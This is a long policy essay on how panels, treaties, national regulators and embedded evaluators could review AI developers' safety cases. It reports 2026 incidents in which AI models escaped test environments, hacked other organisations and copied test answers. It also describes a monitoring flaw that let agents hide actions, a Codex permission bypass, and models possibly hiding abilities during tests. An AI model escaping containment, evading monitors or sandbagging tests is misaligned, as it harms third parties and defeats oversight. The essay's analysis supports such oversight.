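The committee has also set limits. According to the People's Health Movement, a network that campaigns for the destruction of the remaining smallpox virus stocks, the committee had concluded by 2019 that developing safer vaccines required no live virus beyond the studies it had already approved. This finding did not lead to the stocks' destruction, and the committee later advised by consensus that the virus should be kept for other research. The Assembly endorsed this advice in 2024, with another review due by 2029.

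### The EU panel and qualified alerts

The EU's scientific panel comes closest to these bodies in AI. According to the European Commission, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its 60 members include Bengio, who is also on the UN Panel. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for the developer. The Act presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. An alert must name a contact at the developer and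 give the facts and the panel's reasons.

Members can start preparing an alert without waiting for the Commission, a government or a company to ask. A simple majority of the panel must then vote for it, or at least 31 people if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start when it receives an answer. It may demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model, request changes or close the alert. These rules come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

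If at least a third of the panel's members agree, the expert leading a task may ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a developer. The Office can refuse, and only that expert and the colleagues assigned to the task may read any documents it obtains.

The main attraction of the panel's power to issue alerts is its independence, but the payment rules discourage members from using it. The Commission pays experts who lead or contribute to tasks that the AI Office has requested, while the regulation provides no fee for an alert that members begin themselves. Their travel costs may be covered, though an expert with a university job would still have to investigate a large company largely in unpaid time.

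As of late November 2026, there is no public record of a qualified alert. The European Commission did not mention one in its account of the panel's meeting on 23 November, where members were still deciding the scope of their first work on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control. The panel could have sent one privately, since the regulation lists opinions and recommendations among the things that must be published but does not list alerts separately.

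Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission intended to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models from August 2025 until it gained full powers to investigate companies a year later. But it didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

The incidents of 2026 then became an early test of the law. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the two companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the panel helped write the Commission's later questions, but that there was doubt about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. An advisory panel for safety cases would need clear rules on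 this, because if its remit began at public release, it could not examine a model that had already broken into another company's systems during testing.

An alert also differs from an opinion on a safety case. To issue one, the panel needs only grounds for suspicion and need not work through the developer's whole argument. The panel has no corresponding procedure for finding that a safety case is good. A developer would therefore have little reason to volunteer evidence, because the best result it could hope for is that the panel issues no alert.

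### Who could ask for a review

States could combine parts of these arrangements in a mandate for AI. They would first have to decide who could start a review.

Sweden's government asked for the review of SR-Site. The government of an AI developer's home country would be well placed to do the same, since it could persuade the company to cooperate, but it would also have reasons not to. American officials would hardly want foreign experts to publish doubts about an American company's best model while Chinese companies are trying to catch up, and Chinese officials would feel the same about their own companies' models. Governments of other countries where people use the model have a better motive to ask, but they may be unable to get the documents. Some governments might also request reviews to harass a rival's industry. A panel could reduce this abuse by requiring several governments from different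 regions to support each request.

A developer might ask for a review itself, because a favourable opinion could help it sell to hospitals and ministries in countries that cannot assess the model. But it might submit only its best safety cases and withdraw any that ran into trouble. The panel could discourage this by announcing each submission and withdrawal as it happened. IMO's practice of taking proposals only through governments would work badly for AI, because a developer's home government could then block a review that the developer was willing to undergo.

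The panel could choose cases on its own initiative, as the EU experts can. It could then review cases that governments and companies would prefer not to refer to it, if it had the money to do so. But members could be accused of targeting companies they disliked. Publishing the selection rule in advance would help. For example, the panel could commit to considering any model that its developer reports has crossed a stated threshold for hacking ability.

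An incident could trigger a review automatically. This is roughly what happened in 2026, when the UN Panel wrote its brief on OpenAI and the EU panel held a special meeting on loss of control. Accusations of bias would be less plausible because the panel would not choose which company to review. Reviewers would also have the definite task of finding out whether the developer's safety case had ruled out what went wrong and whether the revised case deals with it.

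Incident reviews come after the harm, and a panel can review only the incidents it hears about. If every report led to a public review, companies would have a reason to report less. A mandate could weaken that incentive by reserving reviews for incidents that affected people outside the company, which are harder to hide.

Of these triggers, an incident seems the easiest to start with. The public already wants an explanation, and a government that would oppose routine reviews may find it awkward to oppose one after a company from its own country has broken into someone else's computers. Developers could later request reviews themselves if they found a favorable opinion useful.

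### Grades of finding

A panel that could only pass or fail a safety case would often have to give a misleading answer. The table shows a possible finer scale, illustrated with the imaginary free online model whose developer argues that it lacks the ability to cause mass deaths.

| Finding | What it would mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence supports the claim for the stated use and period | Testers gave the model the tools that users will have, looked hard for dangerous abilities and found none close to the danger level |
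| Supported within limits | The evidence supports a narrower claim | The tests covered only conversation, so the claim holds if the developer does not connect the model to laboratory software |
| Not supported | The argument has a gap, or other evidence contradicts it | Outside testers brought out an ability that the developer had missed |
| Cannot be assessed: evidence withheld | The panel lacked material that the developer could have supplied | The developer would not show its test records |
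| Cannot be assessed: no adequate method | Nobody yet has a way of settling the question | The model may have recognised the tests and hidden its ability, and no available method can tell |

The scale has no grade of "safe", because governments would still decide how much risk to accept. They could reject a well-supported claim if the stated risk was too high. A grade of "not supported" would not mean that the model is dangerous, since a harmless model can have a poor safety case.

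The developer puts the chance of harm below one in ten million a year. Even if the safety case is otherwise good, no practical set of tests could confirm a figure that small for a new kind of technology. Reviewers might agree that the harm looks very unlikely and still find the number unsupported. They should then grade the numerical claim and explain how it differs from the broader one, since a minister would remember the number.

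A panel that reports "cannot be assessed" needs to specify whether the developer withheld records or the assessment method does not exist, because the two findings create different incentives. If a developer could withhold damaging test records and receive the same neutral grade as a company that had disclosed everything, many developers would withhold them. A public statement that the company refused to supply the records would correctly place the blame on the company. When the method does not exist, the developer may have done nothing wrong, and the finding is mostly useful to researchers and to whoever decides about the release.

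Neither version of this finding should reassure anyone. The UN Panel faced the same problem in its brief on the OpenAI incident. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat its own uncertainty as evidence that AI agents will remain controllable. A decision-maker who places the burden of proof on the developer would treat "cannot be assessed" as a reason to wait. A careless reporter might turn it into "experts find no problem", so a reviewing panel would have to word such findings carefully.

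Reviewers will also disagree. The Nuclear Energy Agency's team reported a consensus, while the smallpox committee voted on its controversial gene. A panel that sought consensus on an AI model might agree only on a very mild statement. A vote, together with the minority's reasons, would be more useful to a government because it could see which evidence the experts interpreted differently.

Each finding should also specify the model version, tools and setting it covers, and it should lapse when any of these changes enough to affect the argument. Otherwise a company could advertise a favourable opinion of last year's model while selling a more capable one.

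### Slower products, steadier science and less rivalry

The three older reviews all had ample time. When SKB applied in 2011, it planned to open the repository in 2025, so a year of review took up a small part of the schedule. SKB says its next full analysis of long-term safety came only after many years of further work, when the government had already approved the application. An AI developer may replace its best model before a year-long review is finished.

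Panels may be able to reduce their workload by reviewing separately the parts of a safety case that change slowly. A developer is likely to use the same general argument for several models, so a panel could examine the argument once and then check only the new evidence. The smallpox researchers who asked in 2013–2014 to extend earlier approvals presumably gave reviewers less work than a new programme would have. But a new AI model is often more than an extension of the old one. If it can do something its predecessor could not, an argument from inability may fail completely, and the panel would have to start again.

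The science was also more settled. Toxicologists have established ways of measuring how poisonous a chemical is and how quickly it breaks down, so IMO's experts could write a common methodology and ask every manufacturer to follow it, though even that had reached its fourth revision in 2017. AI evaluators have no equally settled tests, and the system they are testing may respond to being tested. The UN Panel left open whether present safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. Reviewers of the Swedish repository faced hard questions about copper and groundwater, but their review could not affect how the rock behaved.

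Competition may be the largest difference between SKB and an AI developer. SKB had no competitor in disposing of its waste. Delay was still a problem, because the interim store was due to reach its licensed limit of 8,000 tonnes in 2023, but the company expected to gain some years by getting permission for 10,000. An AI developer that waits six months for an opinion may lose its customers to a company that did not ask for one. Its government may also fear losing a military or economic lead.

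The smallpox committee has continued to work even though the United States and Russia each hold the virus, which suggests that such reviews are possible despite rivalry between states. However, neither country expects to earn billions from the virus or use it to lead the world economy. In all three fields, the people under review had something to gain from cooperating or could not proceed without approval. An AI panel would at first depend on volunteers, and the developers most willing to volunteer would probably be those with the best safety cases. Favourable early opinions would then be poor evidence about the companies that had not volunteered.

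## The view that an international review should decide whether a system goes ahead

Some researchers want an international review with the power to stop the most dangerous systems, because developers can ignore advice. Bad publicity would probably restrain a company that sells mainly to hospitals and ministries. But a company has more reason to accept bad publicity if it believes that it is a few months ahead of its rivals and that the first to release a system will take the market.

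Competition also discourages countries from holding back alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they explain why a government might approve a system it considers too risky. If it refused, it would give up its lead and still face a similar system from abroad. A rule that also bound its rivals would make it much less afraid to refuse.

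No rule currently requires an international review to decide whether an AI system goes ahead. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reports that the safety accord six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, and that no federal law specifically governs their models. A year earlier, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, had called for international "red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that their statement did not specify the lines and that American opposition made action unlikely.

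### A treaty with a conditional halt

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would stop a model only if auditors found it too dangerous. National AI institutes would first set a threshold for the amount of computing used in training, because more computing tends to produce a more capable model and authorities can count chips more easily than they can measure abilities. The paper does not specify the threshold, but earlier proposals it reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

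Crossing the threshold would trigger audits but would not halt development. Institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during development, with access to some or all of its inner workings. These audits would begin early enough to cover failures during testing, like OpenAI's. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management. The institutes could also require a safety case showing that the risks were below a stated level.

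If the institutes determine that the model poses "unacceptable risk", whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the governments that signed the treaty must ensure that development pauses. The paper's abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but the detailed provisions make governments responsible for enforcing the pause. The order would presumably come from the developer's own government.

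The provisions are unclear about what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive, which is the most likely difficulty. They require the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they call for a pause only when the institutes determine that it does. If a model may have recognised its tests and hidden an ability, the institutes can neither be convinced that it is safe nor determine that it is dangerous. The developer should then wait under the first wording but may continue under the second. This could happen often, because Britain's institute has cautioned, as Scholefield and colleagues report, that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A treaty would need to state whether the developer must wait in such cases.

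A review by national institutes might also be less international than the design suggests. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, and the others would then have to accept its results. A government that wanted its leading company to continue could then press its institute not to make the finding.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

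*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation judge governments and leave individual models to national regulators. One co-author, Ó hÉigeartaigh, now chairs the EU's scientific panel.

A group of states would agree on minimum standards and set up an International AI Organization to check whether each country's laws and enforcement met them. For example, the standards might require a country to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. The developer would describe the project to its national regulator in advance, and the developer or an outside body would evaluate the risks. Companies and large data centres would need licences too, and a data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed company.

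Certified countries would enforce the scheme through trade. They would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could make these bans a condition of certification, so that a country that failed to enforce them would lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues point out that punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, whereas under this arrangement a government would need to make an effort to avoid punishing one.

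The scheme borrows from aviation, shipping and the international body that lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. It would suit small states, which could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. It would also keep a developer's secrets with its national regulator, which matters because the leading powers have an incentive to use inspections to learn about one another's best models. These powers have less of a common interest in AI inspections than in nuclear ones, where the states with nuclear weapons all want to stop others from getting them.

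A country that stays out is a serious problem if its products are widely wanted. NDTV reported that the US administration opposes binding rules that might hinder innovation. If Europe and Japan formed the first group, they would have to stop buying goods made with American AI, which could hurt them more than it hurt the United States. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a few large markets could cause the stricter version to collapse. The threat of exclusion therefore works best against countries with small AI industries, whose models cause the least concern.

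Countries would also have to agree on what to certify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the jurisdictions' rules cover similar subjects in similar terms but differ in almost everything else. Only the EU and South Korea use a numerical trigger to decide which models their rules cover. The organisation would need to negotiate something more precise than most of its likely members have adopted at home.

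Those under review could capture such an organisation in two ways. Trager and colleagues suggest giving the most advanced AI states a greater say on its board, which might persuade them to join but would let them supervise themselves. Companies could also shape the standards, since they know the most about the technology. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, though the paper carries a notice that it may not represent employers' views. A board with members from other states and civil society would help, but it would still depend on the leading countries for much of its information.

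### A ban above a fixed line

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much stricter. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

Under one proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Trager and colleagues gave the same upper figure as an example threshold for licensing. A limit of 10²⁴ would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 whose training took about four times that many operations.

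Under the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, a developer above the threshold could not get its project approved with a good safety case, because nobody would review it. They base this on the claim that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to make very advanced AI share human values. If they are right, reviewers could not recognise a sound safety case for such a system.

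The United States and China would at first be the only members of the agreement's governing council. A small council can change the rules quickly. It also gives the final say to the two states with the most to gain from loosening them, and leaves other countries to rely on their distrust of each other.

To check compliance, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A large training run would be difficult to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips. Better algorithms, which let developers reach the same ability with less computing, would be much easier to hide. The agreement therefore also restricts some research and relies on a weaker form of checking, interviews and whistleblowers, to detect violations.

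Counting chips can reveal a forbidden training run, but it is less likely to reveal forbidden use of a finished model, because using a model takes far less computing than training it. If an international body refused approval after training, inspectors would have to establish that the developer was not using the model privately and had not passed on a copy. Controls on training are easier to verify, but they have to be applied before anyone can test the finished system.

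Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, imposing costs on industry, and risking leaks of secrets through inspections. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist.

### The October 2026 letter

The scientists' letter of 13 October 2026, signed by Yoshua Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among others, had about 400 signatories at first and 499 by 19 October, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). The body the scientists asked for is more modest than the regulator described in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

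*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) makes three recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models with hacking abilities should adopt strong containment immediately and, at first, keep those models off the internet by default. Governments and experts should help establish an international body to standardise best practices for models that need more access, and to record containment failures. Organisations must report security incidents involving such failures to that body, which should eventually make them public.

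The scientists did not propose that the body approve, license or halt models, review safety cases, or inspect companies, and they did not say who would punish a company that failed to report. CNA reported that they wanted models to be subject to independent oversight, but the letter does not contain that request. The letter does go beyond a voluntary code, because its wording on reporting is mandatory. Its advice to keep models offline would also prevent many commercial releases if companies followed it strictly, but the decision would remain with the companies.

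Some scientists had asked for more in a 2024 statement reported by Fortune (2024). They wanted an eventual international body to prevent the development of models that endanger the world. It would make sure that states required developers to register models, disclose information and set tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger action. Cybersecurity researchers may have found the narrower 2026 request easier to support. David Lie of the University of Toronto, who signed it, told BetaKit that the drafters had consulted both the AI and security communities.

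Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has raised the idea of an international "technology stability board" that would regulate AI testing, evaluation and release, BetaKit reported.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. According to CNA, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. If he is right, the incidents are weak grounds for a treaty that can halt development, because better-built test environments would solve the problem with much less disruption.

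Several of the incidents fit his account. Anthropic found three break-ins among more than 141,000 test runs, after a testing partner's environment was left connected to the internet by mistake. Meta confirmed a break-in after a similar error. But OpenAI's models got out of a restricted environment, and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI bypassed its restrictions to copy test answers from a website, InfoCom reported. Stronger barriers might have stopped these models too, but the models had also acted in ways their developers did not intend. The signatories accept both explanations and say the incidents may have been an "irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices".

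Even if LeCun is right, outside checks are still needed. Several companies have made containment mistakes, some of which harmed other organisations. An inspector can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet without deciding whether AI could permanently escape human control. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports that some security experts draw a similar conclusion, that the incidents call for tighter oversight but not panic. This supports containment standards and inspections more than it supports an international power to block a model.

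### What approval adds to a scientific finding

The case for an international decision may be stronger for future systems than for those that caused the recent incidents. Even for future systems, approval would depend on value judgements as well as evidence. A short calculation shows where those judgements come in.

Suppose a body must approve or refuse the imaginary free online model, and *p* is the chance that its safety claim is false. Approval is a mistake only if the claim is false. If *H* is the cost of that mistake, the expected cost of approving is *p* × *H*. Refusal is a mistake only if the claim is true. If *D* is the cost of that mistake, the expected cost of refusing is (1 − *p*) × *D*. Refusing is the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which can be rearranged as:

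*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If wrongly approving a model would be 99 times as harmful as wrongly refusing it, the body should refuse the model whenever the chance that the safety claim is false is above 1 in 100. It should therefore refuse even if it is 98% sure that the claim is true.

Scientists can try to estimate *p*. But suppose they put it at 3% and two governments read their report. One thinks a wrong approval would be 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, which makes its threshold 1%, so it refuses. The other has few doctors and expects the model to give millions of people medical advice they could not otherwise get. It thinks a wrong approval would be only nine times as bad, which makes its threshold 10%, so it approves. The governments disagree about how to weigh different people's losses, not about the science, and voters can hold them responsible for that judgement in a way they cannot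 with a panel of experts.

If the developer claims that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is less than one in ten million and the true chance is two in ten million, the claim is false, but approval would do little expected harm. Reviewers should therefore report how far wrong the claim might be, so that *H* reflects the likely consequences and not only the worst ones.

For the most extreme risks, people may disagree more about how likely the harm is than about how harmful a wrong decision would be. In a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. At 10%, refusal is right whenever a wrong approval would be more than nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, and few people would deny that extinction meets that condition. Someone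 who thinks the chance is one in a million could reject MIRI's ban without valuing human life any less. But the survey answers are opinions about AI in general, and no one has a reliable way to turn them into a probability for one system.

The same formula helps explain why advocates of binding review do not want developers to decide. A company might bear the whole loss from a wrongful refusal but only a tenth of the loss from a wrongful approval, because it would never compensate most of the victims. With the original ratio of 99 to 1, its threshold would be about 9%. Even an honest company following its own interests could therefore release a model at about nine times the risk the public should accept.

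An approving body could make the opposite mistake by refusing models too readily. Its officials would take the blame for a disaster, while few people would notice a treatment that arrived late because the body had refused a model. If the officials counted only a tenth of the harm from wrongful refusal, they would refuse models with a chance of failure as low as 0.1%. A treaty could counter this by requiring the body to publish its estimate of the harm a refusal would do, specify what evidence would change its decision, and reconsider by a fixed date. Delaying a model briefly for a decisive test may do little harm, but the harm could be great if the halt lasted for decades.

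None of the three proposals gives a scientific panel the final decision. Trager and colleagues leave decisions about models to national regulators, and Scher and colleagues put governments in charge. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report as ways to build scientific consensus, but they ask the national institutes to decide what risk is "unacceptable". Governments would need to define "unacceptable" before the institutes could apply it in testing. The definition could be a number, like the US nuclear regulator's goal of less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a reactor's core.

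A fixed limit would put pressure on the scientists who estimate the risk. If the limit were 1%, a panel that estimated the risk at 0.8% would allow the model and one that estimated it at 1.2% would stop it, although the evidence could rarely distinguish the two. Developers and governments would lobby over small changes in the estimate. The panel could resist by publishing a range, perhaps 0.3% to 4%, and explaining why it is that wide. A regulator or council of governments would then have to choose whether to wait for better evidence, and explain its choice to the people who would bear the risk.

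## The view that review belongs to national authorities and contracted evaluators

Supporters of this view agree that outsiders should check developers' safety claims, but they think an international panel is the wrong body to do it. The most important evidence is usually secret, and only a government with legal authority over a company can force the company to disclose it and punish leaks. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Evaluators who work in the developer's offices can examine a system while engineers are still changing it, whereas a panel of academics on several continents would often be reading about an outdated version.

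### American promises and European powers

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said that the UN should not dictate AI governance and should focus on core work such as peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also objected to the UN "attempting to regulate or stifle" technologies that she said would decide economic and strategic competition this century.

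The Panel cannot regulate anyone, so the last objection makes more sense as a worry about what the Panel might become. Russia and China both voted for it, and its members include a Russian. If it ever gained access to developers' confidential files, American officials would certainly ask who would read them. However, the US government has not kept Americans off the Panel, and two of them, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are members.

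At home, the US government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so a company could hire a lenient auditor without breaking any law. The federal government has chosen not to seek powers to compel disclosure, so evaluators see only what the companies agree to show them.

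Some states have been more willing to use the law. Illinois's SB 315 addresses outside audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but not to use any. It covers companies with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. California also sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a defendant to produce internal records, which no UN body can do.

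The EU has given much stronger powers to a single authority, the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 it can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

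Those who consider the Act sufficient can argue that an international panel would repeat this work without the power to compel companies to answer. But the Act may not cover a model that escapes during testing, and NPR notes that the Act recommends but does not require outside evaluation of large developers. The Commission also acts for people in the EU, so a government in Africa or South America cannot instruct it to investigate. European governments supported the UN Panel in the February vote, which suggests that they see no conflict between a UN scientific assessment and enforcement in Brussels.

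A think tank called Fathom wants to combine public authority with private testers. Its vice-president, Shana Mansbach, explained the plan at a February 2026 discussion, recorded in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). A government would define the outcomes it wants, such as child safety or controllability, and authorise private organisations to test whether systems achieve them. If someone sued a developer whose system had passed, the court would presume that the developer had met a high standard of care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Mansbach argued that conventional regulation is too slow for AI and that regulators lack technical experts, most of whom work for the leading developers.

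Hiroki Hibuka, a Japanese law professor on the same panel, doubted that executives would pay for audits without a clear economic benefit. He suggested that governments could create one by buying only verified systems. Under Fathom's plan, developers might also take their business to the most lenient tester. The government would need some of the experts it lacks to check the testers' work and withdraw authorisation from bad ones.

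### From short tests to embedded evaluators

Developers have worked with outside testers for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of unreleased models since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged tests of deception, hacking and the ability to plan laboratory work, among other things.

These tests are usually rushed and happen shortly before release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got only four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

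An embedded evaluator works on the developer's premises for weeks or months and uses some of the same internal material as the developer's employees. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 and published a summary in October. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and lent them computers that stayed in the building.

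They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass its security limits and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

Both flaws would be defeaters for a controllability case, and an international panel that read only published documents would probably have missed them. The pilot is therefore good evidence that some of the most useful review has to happen inside the company. It also shows that little of that review may reach anyone else. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

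In September Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic soon announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for its assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish. This is sensible for a flaw that hackers could exploit, but a long enough delay could also keep bad news from the public until after a release.

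### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. It linked the agreements to its promises under the White House accord, ITPro reports, and described the assessments as complementing its own safety cases. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

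| Evaluator | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records, monitoring data and approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of what it did, and alerts from monitoring |
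| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks on site, with selected models, test results, safety case documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without published detail |

Apollo's assignment is the closest to a review of a controllability case. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to examine: whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during OpenAI's internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The other findings depend heavily on the last one, because a record containing no attempts is weak evidence that none took place if monitors could not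 have seen them.

OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code, datasets and training results, including the models' reasoning where available, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can also question versions of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, and OpenAI makes the selection.

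METR can set its own priorities within the one training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed. In October, METR argued that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. A second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will look at how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). The two organisations then hope to spend about eight weeks in early 2027 studying how test results affect decisions to release a model. A safety case needs to show this effect, because testing protects people only if the results can change what the company does.

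Apollo plans two public reports, which had not appeared by early December. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but again it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge, which improves on the terms of the summer pilot. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

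The public may learn less from the other evaluators' work. Thezvi reports that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have the fewest other ways to check. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

Altman had promised evaluators access like an employee's, but critics say the agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without prior approval. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also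 reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo has since criticised the pilot. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said in December that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

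A narrow assessment can still be honest and useful if nobody mistakes it for approval of the whole company. A greater problem is how much influence the company under review has over what evaluators may see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the research teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own criticism supports much of the magazine's argument about access.

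Evaluators may also have financial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. METR has disclosed that such benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports. Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest, because another part of its business works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. Neither firm's press release about the evaluation addressed this.

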